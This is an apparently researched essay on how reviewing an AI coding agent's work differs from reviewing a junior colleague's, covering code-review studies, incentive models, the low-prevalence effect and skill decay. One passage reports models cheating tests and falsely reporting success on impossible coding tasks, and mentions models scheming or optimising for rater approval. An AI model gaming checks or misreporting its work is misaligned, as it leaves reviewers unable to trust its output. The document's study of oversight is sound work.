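# Reviewing an AI agent's work compared with reviewing a junior colleague's

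## What review of a junior colleague's work relies on

In a review, someone other than the author examines finished work before anyone relies on it, then approves, corrects or rejects it. For example, a law partner reads a new associate's draft brief, or a senior programmer reads a trainee's code. The author in these cases is a junior colleague, meaning someone less experienced who should learn from having a senior person check their work.

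Many of the same senior people now also check the work of AI agents. An AI agent is a system that runs on a language model, uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, and hands over a finished result. That result, like the associate's brief or the trainee's code, is the artifact under review. Often the review procedure hasn't changed, so the agent's work arrives in the same queue and form, and the same person approves it. Whether the procedure still works depends on what it relied on before. Software has the fullest record of that because programmers' review tools store every comment.

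### One change, two authors

A hypothetical online shop wants to give 10 percent off orders of €100 or more, so the code that calculates the checkout price needs a new rule.

The shop's live site runs from one shared body of code, which nobody edits directly. A programmer changes a copy and then opens a pull request, a proposal that shows the lines to add and remove, with a description in ordinary language. Automated tests run next. Each test is a small program that runs the code on a known case (a €120 basket) and compares the result with the one the test's writer expected (€108). If the tests pass and a reviewer approves, someone merges the change into the shared code, and customers start to get the discount.

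The junior colleague takes a day and a half. Her pull request has thirty lines, two tests and some awkward names. She has written "more than €100" where the shop wanted "€100 or more", so an order of exactly €100 gets no discount. At the end of her description, she asks how to treat gift cards. The reviewer spots the boundary mistake at once because he has made it himself. He goes to her desk and explains that gift cards must not count towards the €100, because the shop would then be selling store credit at a discount. She corrects the code and adds tests. A month later, when she writes a rule for free delivery, she excludes gift cards without a reminder.

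The agent gets the same one-line request and takes six minutes. Its pull request has 140 lines, clear names, a full description and eleven passing tests. The code handles the boundary correctly but counts gift cards towards the threshold. A customer who buys a €60 coat and a €50 gift card has a basket of €110, gets €11 off and pays €99, when the correct price is €110. One of the eleven tests contains such a basket and expects €99, so it passes because of the mistake.

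The made-up shop example is slanted. A junior can also misread the rule about gift cards and keep quiet, and an agent can ask about it. Only counts of real errors can show how often either happens.

### What review does besides finding defects

For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44 percent ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing. The researchers then sorted 570 comments from actual reviews and found that only 14 percent concerned defects, mostly small logical errors, while 29 percent were about making the code cleaner or easier to read. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) reported similar results from Google in *Modern Code Review*. They asked 44 developers about a change that had just gone through review. Two said that the comments had found a bug, yet all 44 agreed that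 review at Google was valuable.

These counts probably understate what review does for correctness. One comment about a wrong price can matter more than fifty about names. Google also writes, in a published chapter on its own practice, that authors take extra care when they know a colleague will read the change. Still, catching bugs can't be the only reason all 44 agreed.

Reviewing a junior colleague's work is partly teaching. Developers in their first year at Google typically get more than twice as many comments per change as those who have been there longer, and Sadowski and colleagues take the later decline as support for the idea that the teaching works. The decline may also occur because reviewers ask less of people they have come to trust. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), a survey of people who write research software, 78 percent of respondents rated mentoring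 within review as important or very important.

The reviewer also learns from the junior. The reviewer at the shop now knows that a discount rule exists and where it is, and can repair it if the junior leaves. It is hard to measure how much knowledge is shared this way. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) says that earlier studies use "knowledge transfer" and related terms loosely, and that pointing out a defect already transfers knowledge. The remark about gift cards, for example, both pointed out a defect and transferred knowledge.

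Over many reviews, the reviewer also learns the author's strengths and weaknesses. After twenty pull requests he knows, for example, that this junior tests conscientiously but is weak on boundaries, and he reads accordingly. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) lists the cues that earlier research found reviewers use: the author's past contributions, familiarity with that part of the system, and responsiveness to questions during the review.

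Finally, review establishes who is responsible for the work, because the pull request records its author and approver. Software engineers interviewed for *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024) described review as a check that holds team members to the standard their peers expect.

### Six assumptions

Review of a junior colleague's work relies on six things that are usually true. The author understands the work and can answer questions about it. Polish is a sign of care. The errors are of a familiar kind. The work takes longer to produce than to check. The author learns from corrections and is accountable for the result. Each of these sometimes fails with people too, but with an agent all six are less reliable at once.

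**The author understands the work and can be questioned.** Understanding the change was the main difficulty for the reviewers at Microsoft. They read the description, tried running the code, sent emails and, as a last resort, talked to the author in person 20 to 40 percent of the time. Talking to the author works because an author normally has to understand a system to change it. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software researcher Spinellis calls this a built-in control gate, because a programmer who does not understand the code can't make progress with it. A working change is therefore some evidence that its author understands the code.

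A working change from an agent is not evidence that any person understands it. The reviewer can ask the agent the gift-card question and will often get a useful answer. But the engineer Osmani points out in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that the tools usually discard the agent's reasoning once the code exists, and a new session then has little more information than the reviewer has. Osmani suggests attaching a log to the pull request that records what the agent intended and what it ruled out. At the shop, this would help only if the agent had recognised that gift cards involved a choice. The reviewer could also ask the person who gave the agent its task, but that person may not have read the code. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) analyses writing by programmers including Simon Willison, who complains about junior engineers giving their coworkers "giant, untested"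 pull requests from a language model and expecting reviewers to handle the rest.

**Polish is a sign of care.** A junior colleague needs an afternoon to write a clear description and a good set of tests. One who spent that time has probably also thought about the awkward cases, so the reviewer can reasonably relax a little. Clumsy work, in turn, shows the reviewer where to look. An agent produces the clear description and the tests with almost no effort, whether or not it has handled the awkward cases correctly. The programmer ashwhall (2025) writes in *Coding LLMs* that reviewers lower their guard because an agent's code looks like the work of an experienced colleague.

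**The errors are familiar.** Spinellis lists many kinds of programmer error, including slips, lapses, overload, overconfidence and anchoring on a first idea. A reviewer who thinks differently from the author has a fair chance of noticing most of them. He argues that faulty code from a language model is harder to catch because the model produces likely text, and likely text looks right. ashwhall reasons from the same mechanism and describes a model that proposed database code, then added a note that it would not work as intended. Nobody had run the code in that chat, and an agent that runs its own tests should catch many faults of that sort. This objection applies less to the programmer Glyph's point in *What Is Code Review For?*. He expects gaps in the tests from a beginner and some old habits from a veteran, but he can't predict a model's mistakes from a level of experience, because even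 a sophisticated model can make a very common one. None of the three counted errors, so these are predictions about where to look.

**Producing takes longer than checking.** A senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, which Osmani calls a happy accident. In Google's logs from 2014 to 2016, the median change touched 24 lines, the median developer wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four, and reviewing took an average of 3.2 hours a week. An agent can write a thousand lines in minutes, about as much as forty of those median changes. Glyph puts the limit of human concentration at about 400 lines at a time, so reviewing the thousand lines would take three sittings. Osmani advises teams to have their agents submit small changes, but reviewing large numbers of them still fills the week.

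**The author learns from corrections.** An agent will usually revise its code when a reviewer objects, but the comments do not normally retrain the model, so the next task starts from the same model. An instruction file, kept in the project and read by the agent before each task, can carry a correction forward. The reviewer adds a line saying that gift cards never count towards an order threshold. Glyph doubts that this works as a memory, because models handle their instructions worse as the text grows. He offers no measurements, and his objection applies more to a long list of instructions than to one line. The file also reaches every session that anyone on the team starts, while a junior's lesson reaches her colleagues only when she passes it on. Where a machine can check the rule, Glyph would add an automated test instead, which seems safer for prices. But neither a file nor a test will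 train a colleague to review discount rules herself in two years.

**The author answers for the result.** If a junior's change fails on a Saturday, someone phones her, so she has a reason to get it right. An agent has no such stake. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) reviews the product documentation of four coding agents and eighteen policy documents from seven providers. The terms make the user responsible for the output, much as some professional rules treat AI as an assistant whose work the professional answers for. But nothing in the documentation collected creates a record that the user did the check the terms require. An approval shows that someone with authority approved the change, but not what that person understood. Farrag and Saber note that this was true long before agents. But a junior at least understood the change when she wrote it, whereas the person approving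 an agent's change may be the first to read it and the only one who answers for it.

### Review and supervision

Reviewing finished work is only one part of supervising a junior colleague, which also includes setting the task, watching the work, teaching, and answering for the result. For example, a senior who glances at the junior's screen on the first afternoon and mentions gift cards prevents a mistake that the reviewer would otherwise have to find later.

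With agents, steering the work is easily confused with inspecting it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the people involved in agents' pull requests often steered the agent but did not independently inspect the code. Steering can be very valuable. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, runs 20 to 30 agents in parallel and ships around 40 pull requests a day. Chen has largely stopped reading the code. Instead, he writes detailed plans beforehand and has an automated gate check the results. Osmani warns that this suits a builder who has no large team and no ten-year-old system to protect.

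A person who directed the work is also a poor substitute for a second reader. If she did not think of gift cards when she wrote the request, she has no particular reason to think of them when she reviews code that looks finished.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. The idea comes from human-factors research, which studies how people work with equipment. Early experiments used simulated flight. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) found that participants without a computer aid did better than those with a very reliable but imperfect one.

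Spinellis applies the idea to code review, where a reviewer may accept a wrong suggestion, such as a duplicated routine, or overlook something the machine left out, such as a test. The parallel is reasonable but loose, because the flight aid monitored a task the participant was performing, while a code reviewer judges a finished product and is supposed to have no other task at the time.

### Two starting positions

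One view is that reviewers should judge work the same way whoever made it. The programmer Armin Ronacher, who also appears in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, writes that he treats every line as his responsibility, "judged as if I wrote it myself". Osmani recommends "Tier by risk, not by author", so that a configuration change gets an automated check and a glance, while anything that touches payments gets a full review. The shop loses the same €11 whoever wrote the discount rule, so the rule belongs in the strict tier. Review rules based on authorship are also hard to apply, because people prompt agents, rewrite parts of the output and submit the mixture under their own names. Rahman and colleagues note that reviewers can rarely tell exactly which lines came from where.

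On this view, a reviewer can treat an agent as a fast junior. ashwhall recommends doing so, examining every line and questioning every assumption. But he calls the model a "permanent" junior in his essay's subtitle, and so abandons the fifth assumption.

The opposing view is that reviewers should check work differently depending on whether a person or an agent produced it. Glyph wants reviewers to treat code generators more adversarially than colleagues, and to put their effort into automated checks that make the agent's run fail, since encouragement and explanation are wasted on it. Monperrus (2026) goes much further in *The End of Code Review*. He argues that review is based on the unstated assumption that people write code and other people check it independently. In his view, once agents write the code, human approval becomes a rubber stamp that slows delivery and provides no assurance,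 so other agents should do the checking and people should step in for high-risk changes or when an agent reports uncertainty.

Monperrus presents no new data, and he concedes that models of the same family may share blind spots. In the checkout change, a second agent working from the same one-line request would have no better source for the shop's gift card policy than the first had. Using a different model would not obviously help, because only the staff know the policy. His case is stronger against skimming an agent's pull request and approving it because the tests pass, a habit that Glyph and Osmani also object to.

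Both sides would refuse to merge the agent's discount rule if they knew what it did to gift cards, so they agree on the standard for acceptance. Google already separates that standard from the way a change is checked. Nearly every change there needs review, but an intern's change needs approval from an owner of that part of the code, while a project lead who owns it needs only the consent of any one engineer. The two sides disagree about how to look for errors. A reviewer who reads the agent's change as he would a junior's checks the boundary, skims the tests, sees them pass and finds nothing wrong. A reviewer who starts from the shop's rules and asks what should count towards €100 before opening the code has a better chance of finding the €11. Whether the second approach is worth the extra effort across thousands of changes depends on how much agents' errors differ from people's, and on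 how much reviewers miss when they read both in the same way.

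## Theoretical reasons why review of an agent's work may catch less

A reviewer can miss an error because it is hard to see or because he does not look hard enough. Theorists have given reasons to expect both when an AI agent did the work. The arguments about the errors come mainly from AI safety research, and those about the reviewer from economics and psychology. Few of these arguments rest on counts from real reviews. A manager can use them to identify conditions that would weaken review, but she then has to check whether those conditions hold where she works.

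### Four arguments about the errors

The fullest case is *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute. They ask what would happen if agents took over alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Even without deliberate sabotage, they argue, agents could produce research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that nobody notices.

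Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A task is crisp if experts agree on what counts as success and can check it, as with the code for an experiment. Other tasks are fuzzy, and on some of these human judgement is systematically wrong. Suppose the online shop wants to know whether its discount raised sales or only moved purchases that customers would have made anyway. A junior analyst or an agent can write a persuasive report either way, and the manager can't look up the answer. Bowkis and colleagues accept that review will miss some errors in such a report whoever wrote it, but they claim that an agent's errors will be harder to find than a person's.

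One reason is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their output, which reinforces whatever the raters approve of. On fuzzy tasks, raters sometimes approve wrong answers, so training leaves in the errors they don't notice while removing the rest. Later reviewers tend to overlook much the same kinds of error, so they are likely to miss most of the errors that remain.

This is a better reason to expect a lower catch rate (the share of the errors present that the reviewer finds) than to expect more missed errors. For example, if a reviewer finds 90 percent of 80 obvious errors and 20 percent of 20 subtle ones, he catches 76 and misses 24. If training then removes 70 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, he catches 13 of the remaining 30. His catch rate falls from 76 to 43 percent, but he misses only 17 errors. He would miss more errors than before only if training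 also created new subtle ones, for example by rewarding a confident summary of a weak result. Bowkis and colleagues think that optimisation could make errors harder to spot over time. An earlier experiment on training for human approval had tested this idea on human evaluators.

Junior colleagues want approval too. An associate soon learns which arguments a partner likes, and a trainee analyst may learn to leave out charts that raise awkward questions. But a junior learns from perhaps a few hundred reviews, and also from changes that later fail and clients who complain. The difference between a junior and an AI agent is one of degree, and it depends on how the developer trained the model. If automated tests supply the reward, training pushes the model to pass the tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own 2026 documents, which report that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus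 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. They add that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

Agents may also make mistakes that people don't, because they work differently from people. Reviewers have learned to look for the mistakes people make, so they may miss an agent's mistake even when it would be trivial to correct. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a test of whether a model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so reviewers are not in the habit of checking for it.

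But strangeness can also help a reviewer, because a mistake that no colleague would make may stand out, whereas "more than €100" in place of "€100 or more" looks fine to anyone reading quickly. The argument about strangeness is also slightly at odds with the one about training, since raters who reject odd-looking work will train away the mistakes that look odd and leave the strange ones that look normal. Unfamiliarity also wears off. The reviewer who needed twenty pull requests to learn one junior's habits can learn an agent's habits too, and what he learns applies to every session that runs on the same model, though he has to start again when the developer replaces the model.

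People may be unable to evaluate some work at all. Bowkis and colleagues expect that solutions for systems more capable than people could rely on concepts, or on patterns learned from vast amounts of data, that no person can follow. A reviewer who can't follow an argument can't find the error in it. A discount rule doesn't pose this problem. Seniors also already approve some work they can't follow. For example, a law partner who knows no tax law signs off on a tax specialist's memo because he trusts her training and record. A milder version of the problem is common now, when a reviewer could follow the agent's 140 lines in an afternoon but has only twenty minutes.

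Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes because they share their weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine the output), training data and training process. If three reports each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, all three are wrong one time in a thousand. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, all three are wrong one time in ten. A manager who treats three such reports as independent confirmations because they agree will be far too confident, even if the uncertainty stated in each report is correct.

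People's errors cluster too. Bowkis and colleagues list shared biases among human reviewers and shared methods within a research field as sources of correlated error, alongside the agents' shared weights. Three analysts who share a university, a textbook and a boss don't make their errors independently. But they probably differ more than three sessions of one model do, and a manager can usually see what they have in common. Shared errors have one advantage, because a reviewer who finds one knows to look for it in all the model's other work.

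From these four arguments, Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents' research might contain more errors after review than equivalent human research. Much of their alarm comes from working on alignment, where the first sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system. In most other work, mistakes that get past a reviewer are found later, when an experiment fails to replicate or an accountant notices the missing €11. For an ordinary company, the useful question is how soon someone would notice a missed error, and how much damage it would have done by then.

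### Judging the work and judging how it was made

The tax memo illustrates a distinction Carlsmith draws in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* between two ways of evaluating work. Output-focused evaluation examines the work itself, for example by reading the code or redoing the calculation. Process-focused evaluation examines what produced the work, such as the author's training, motives and past conduct. Most real evaluation mixes the two, and it depends more on process as output-focused evaluation becomes weaker.

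People's long experience of reviewing research isn't enough to show that they can review an agent's work because, as Carlsmith points out, the research they reviewed was done by people. A researcher usually has good evidence that a colleague is mostly trying to do good work and isn't telling her what she wants to hear. Comparable evidence about an AI system may be harder to get. If so, a reviewer has to examine an agent's work more thoroughly than a colleague's to be equally confident in it.

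Agents offer some process evidence that people can't. A reviewer can easily give an agent the same task a hundred times with its memory wiped in between, which is impossible with a junior colleague. Carlsmith calls such work behavioural science. Researchers study how a system behaves on tasks where they can check the answers well, and try to establish whether it behaves the same way where they can't. He also hopes for transparency tools that examine a model's internal workings. He thinks behavioural science could be extremely powerful so long as the system isn't scheming, and he is fairly optimistic about research that experiments can test. He worries more about work that people can check only by thinking and arguing about it. By that standard, the discount rule is easy to evaluate, and the report on whether the discount worked is harder.

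### What careful checking is worth to the reviewer

Even a reviewer who could spot every error has to decide how hard to look. Economists model that decision with three quantities: *p*, the probability that an item contains an error; *e*, the reviewer's effort, from 0 for none to 1 for all he can give; and *q*(*e*), his catch rate at that effort. An error escapes when the producer makes it and the reviewer misses it, so the probability of an escaped error is

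*p*(1 − *q*(*e*)).

Effort costs the reviewer time and concentration worth *c*(*e*). Suppose his employer can't observe his effort, and pays him a bonus *b* for every item that turns out to be correct. His expected payoff per item is then

*b*[1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*))] − *c*(*e*).

A little more effort raises the catch rate by *q*′(*e*), the slope of *q* at that point. It raises his chance of the bonus only by *p* *q*′(*e*), because care makes a difference only on items that contain an error. It costs him *c*′(*e*), the slope of *c*. He stops adding effort when the gain equals the cost, at *b* *p* *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*). To sustain effort *e*, the employer therefore has to offer

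*b* = *c*′(*e*) / (*p* *q*′(*e*)).

The error rate is in the denominator. Halve it and the bonus has to double, and as it approaches zero the bonus grows without limit. (The derivation assumes that each extra bit of effort costs at least as much as the previous one and finds no more.)

Invented figures illustrate the effect. Suppose that a reviewer who exerts effort *e* catches a share *e* of errors, that this effort costs him €5 × *e*², and that the employer wants *e* = 0.8. To get that effort, the employer must pay a bonus of €40 per correct item when the producer errs 20 percent of the time, €200 at 4 percent and €800 at 1 percent. In each case, checking costs the reviewer €3.20 and raises his expected bonus by €6.40. The rest of the bonus rewards him for the producer's accuracy. At a 1 percent error rate, he would collect an average of €792 per item for approving everything unread.

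Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School formalised this problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, *When better AI makes oversight harder*, they conclude that a rational manager may delay a better system, run it without a human check, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert. The summary also recommends systems whose weak points are predictable. The reviewer can then skip items where the formula's *p* is tiny and focus on those where it is large.

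Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that no bonus based only on the accuracy of the results can escape the problem. Random spot checks don't help, because when errors are rare, nearly all the checked items are correct anyway. For simple bonuses, the expected payment grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the error rate. For the most general schemes, and a reviewer who is neutral about risk, their lower bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p*. As the error rate falls from 20 percent to 1 percent, 1/*p* rises twentyfold and its logarithm not quite threefold. Both bounds grow without limit as errors become rarer, but under the general result the problem could be much milder at the error rates a company would actually meet.

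The model also rules out negative pay, and its result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose the employer paid a flat fee and fined the reviewer €200 for each escaped error. At a 4 percent error rate, the reviewer's incentive would be the same as with the €200 bonus, but the expected fine would be only €1.60 per item. A professional who can lose her licence over a document she signed is in roughly this position. But the fine still has to grow as errors become rarer, and there is a limit to how much a reviewer can lose.

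Yin and colleagues propose sentinel tasks as a remedy. With a small probability *ρ*, the employer deliberately makes the AI's output wrong, and pays the reviewer a bonus if he corrects it. The reviewer doesn't know which items are sentinels when he chooses his effort. For a risk-neutral reviewer the condition becomes *ρ* *b* *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*), which no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. In the invented example, sentinels in 5 percent of items and a bonus of €160 per correction would again sustain an effort of 0.8. The bonuses would cost the employer an average of €6.40 per item, however good the agent became. Sentinels are a form of planted error, and they work only if reviewers can't tell them from the agent's natural mistakes.

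Few reviewers receive a bonus per correct item, so the formula is best applied to any reward that depends on results, including reputation and the satisfaction of finding a bug. Reviewing a junior colleague's work brings a further reward, because correcting her also teaches her and makes her a better colleague. This benefit does not disappear when her error rate falls, but a reviewer of an agent's work misses most of it.

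*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides both whether to hand a task to an AI system and how carefully to check the result. The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks he hands over, so his best choice is to hand over all of them or none. Of two workers with almost the same ability to detect errors, one may therefore do every task by hand while the other delegates them all, possibly without checking the results. Neither has automation bias, but they stand to lose different things from their employer, who would often have wanted more checking.

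*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that people without a suitable incentive to verify AI recommendations accept them by default, even when their own judgement would have served them better. Bonuses tailored to the situation could also lead people to rely less on an AI that was clearly superior. To set such bonuses well, an employer would need to know each person's effort and accuracy, which are hard to observe.

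### Fewer errors in more work

Even if reviewers catch a smaller share of an agent's errors, its work may be no more dangerous than a junior colleague's, because the agent may make fewer errors. Suppose a junior makes an error in 20 percent of items and the reviewer catches 80 percent of those errors. The agent makes an error in 4 percent of items, and the reviewer, less attentive this time, catches 30 percent of those errors. The agent also produces three items in the time the junior needs for one.

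| | Items | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 100 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Agent, same volume | 100 | 4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Agent, three times the volume | 300 | 12 | 3.6 | 8.4 |

After review, 2.8 percent of the agent's items contain errors, compared with 4 percent of the junior's. Even if the reviewer approved everything unread, the agent's rate would only rise to 4 percent. But at three times the junior's volume, the agent's total of missed errors is more than twice the junior's. The reviewer would have to catch two thirds of the agent's errors to make the totals equal. At a catch rate of 30 percent, the agent's total exceeds the junior's once the agent produces about 1.4 times as much work.

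Whether the rate or the total matters depends on what the extra 200 items are for. If the shop needed them and would otherwise have had juniors write them, 12 errors would have got through, so 8.4 is an improvement. If they exist only because code has become easy to produce, the shop has taken on extra errors for little benefit. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) argues that the absolute number of failures is what counts where one mistake can do severe harm, as in patent examination, court filings and peer review.

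Naito also explains why the catch rate may fall as volume rises. Reviewers with *C* hours can properly review *V* items that each need *L* hours only if *V* × *L* ≤ *C*. Beyond that point, they either leave some items unread or read all of them less thoroughly. If the number of items triples and the hours stay the same, a reviewer who used to spend 24 minutes on each item has eight. As evidence that time matters, Naito cites research which found that patent examiners searched less and granted more patents when a promotion cut the hours they had for each application. Those patents were also less likely to be valid.

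He then assumes that the load grows by a fixed percentage each year while the number of reviewers grows by a fixed amount, so the load must eventually exceed capacity. If the load grows 30 percent a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers delays that moment by only 2.6 years. These rates are assumptions, and his argument applies where anyone may submit work, as at a patent office. In a company, by contrast, a manager who sees the queue growing can tell the team to run fewer agents.

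The reviewer also can't tell from his own experience whether the agent is excellent or he is missing most of its mistakes, because he sees only the errors he catches. The table's column of caught errors shows that he finds errors in 16 of every 100 of the junior's items and in about one of every 100 of the agent's. He would find the same number if the agent's error rate were 1.2 percent instead of 4 percent and he caught every error.

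### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists have found that people miss things more often when the things are rare, because they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for a target on a screen. People missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of screens had one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Researchers have since observed this low-prevalence effect with baggage X-rays, driving hazards and mammograms.

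In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe an influential account of why people miss rare targets, which involves two thresholds. The quitting threshold determines how long a person searches before concluding that there is nothing to find, and people who seldom find anything stop sooner. The identification threshold is how much evidence a person needs before deciding that something is a target, and it rises as targets become rarer. Earlier studies attributed most of the low-prevalence effect to this rise in the identification threshold, and found that sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other things, changes little. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) dispute the role of quitting in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*. They studied displays that people watch continuously,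 where there is no separate search to abandon, and they attribute the misses there to activation thresholds.

A reviewer can sensibly require more evidence of a fault before querying an agent's work than before querying a junior colleague's. Suppose a puzzling line is five times as likely to occur in a faulty change as in a sound one. If 20 percent of the junior's changes are faulty, one containing such a line has about a 56 percent chance of being faulty. If 4 percent of the agent's changes are faulty, the chance is about 17 percent. A reviewer who queries only changes that are probably wrong will therefore query the junior's and pass the agent's, and he will be right to pass the agent's about five times in six. But if missing an error does far more harm than asking a question, he should query both.

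It is uncertain how well this carries over to code or legal briefs, because a code reviewer is searching for errors of no fixed form, whereas a baggage screener knows roughly what a knife looks like. Expertise doesn't obviously protect against the effect, since radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices. Feedback may matter more. Caruso and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead counted more and more doubtful cases as targets. A code reviewer gets one-sided feedback, since the tests pass and usually nobody complains. That could teach the reviewer to expect no errors, but none of these experiments tested this.

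Organisations could plant errors so that reviewers encounter them more often. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that planting known targets and giving feedback on them reduced misses in a laboratory search for letters, mainly for the kind of target planted.

### What a clean record supports

A reviewer who has found nothing wrong for months will want to check less, but his record only rules out error rates above a level that depends on how many items he has checked. If each item independently has probability *p* of containing an error, the chance that 100 items contain none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is just under 5 percent when *p* is 3 percent. A clean run of 100 checks therefore rules out error rates above about 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, but not lower rates. Ruling out rates above 1 percent takes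 299 clean checks, and ruling out rates above 0.1 percent takes roughly 3,000.

Inferring a low error rate from a run of clean checks assumes that the reviewer would have noticed every error. Clean checks are weaker evidence when the reviewer is less careful. If he catches 30 percent of errors and the agent errs in 10 percent of items, he will find an error in only 3 percent of them, so 100 clean checks are compatible with an actual error rate of almost 10 percent.

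The same arithmetic applies to a junior, and a hundred good pull requests don't prove that she errs less than 3 percent of the time either. But her reviewer also has process-focused evidence, because he has heard her explain her choices and knows what she asks about when she is unsure. She will also be the same person next month, with a month's more experience, whereas an agent may by then run on a new model that the 100 checks didn't cover. The new model may be better on average and still do worse on this shop's tasks, so a cautious reviewer would treat the old record as a hint and count again from zero.

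A new task weakens the record in a similar way, because the sample has to resemble the work to come. One hundred clean changes to web page layouts are little evidence that an agent will get discount rules right, and 100 discount rules from a shop that sold no gift cards could not have revealed the gift-card mistake. However, an agent's record can be much larger than any junior's. No one can pool the records of 30 juniors to learn about one of them, but everyone who uses the same version of a model on similar tasks could pool their checks, and 3,000 checks would then not be many.

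Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, mention a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never discover whether it is better than they are, because of how they verify its output and because they explore too little. Qi and Wang also analyze what happens when a worker misjudges an AI system's ability. A worker who overrates the system withdraws too much effort, and over some range a more capable system then makes joint results worse. If the worker underrates it, a better system still improves results, but more slowly. Too much trust is therefore more dangerous for results, although too little leads the worker to spend time on checks that could have been used elsewhere.

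### Checking skill that goes unused

So far, the reviewer's ability has stayed fixed while his effort, expectations and time have varied. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models how that ability changes. In the model, an organisation's staff review changes to its software with the help of an automated checker. Their skill at finding errors unaided declines over time, and practice and training replenish it only after a delay. Practice also reduces output, because people get less work done by hand.

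In the model, human skill and the checker both provide evidence about whether an item is faulty. The more evidence there is already, the less a further unit of skill adds. A better checker therefore makes skill less valuable on ordinary days, and the organisation pays for less of it. The managers choose this even though they foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every missed error, so the result doesn't depend on complacency.

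Gan and Gan illustrate this with a simulation. With a weak checker, staff keep up all their routine practice, and the organisation's detection rate falls from 86.8 percent of errors to 75.0 percent when the checker first fails. With a very good checker, staff keep up no routine practice, and the rate falls from 99.3 percent to 21.5 percent. This second organisation starts rebuilding at once, and after ten periods its detection rate is about six percentage points below the first's. Averaged over all periods, the organisation with the better checker still misses fewer errors (8.8 percent against 15.0), but it misses more while the checker is out of action (41.3 percent against 23.0).

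Retraining after the failure comes too late for the first decisions. Suppose the organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. If it starts at exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 before the training takes effect. To stay at 1 or above until then, it has to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. Trainees who are due to become competent in the meantime reduce the extra skill it needs at the start, but an organisation that has stopped hiring juniors because agents do their work has no such trainees.

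The organisation can also cope without more skill by postponing decisions, finding a second checker or accepting more false alarms. In the simulation, letting reviewers flag 20 percent of sound items instead of 5 percent raises the detection rate at the start of a failure from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. All of these measures require someone to notice that the checker has failed.

The percentages come from the model's assumptions, and no one has yet measured the whole mechanism in a workplace. Gan and Gan point to a study of colonoscopy at several medical centres. After the centres introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4 percent of procedures, down from 28.4 percent before. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could explain part of the fall. Some regulators already act on the same concern. To fly a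 type of aircraft, an American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type in the previous 90 days, and a licensed reactor operator must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep active status.

Reviewing agents' work might preserve the skill, which would weaken the argument. That depends largely on how many errors the reviewer finds, since he learns from those. In the invented figures above, he finds 16 errors in every 100 items from a junior and about one in every 100 from an agent. Gan and Gan propose regular tests without the automated checker, on items whose faults the testers already know. Such tests would have to be large to detect the skill a team loses in a single period. In Gan and Gan's example, 100 faulty and 100 sound items are too few for that, though they are enough to show that a team falls well short of its target.

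## How errors in agents' work compare with errors in people's work

Several groups of researchers have counted the errors in machine-written work, and a few have compared them with errors in people's work. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) started with 507,044 functions, short pieces of code that each do one job, which people had written in Python or Java for public projects. For each function, they collected versions that three language models, ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder, wrote from a description of what it should do.

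### What automatic checkers flag

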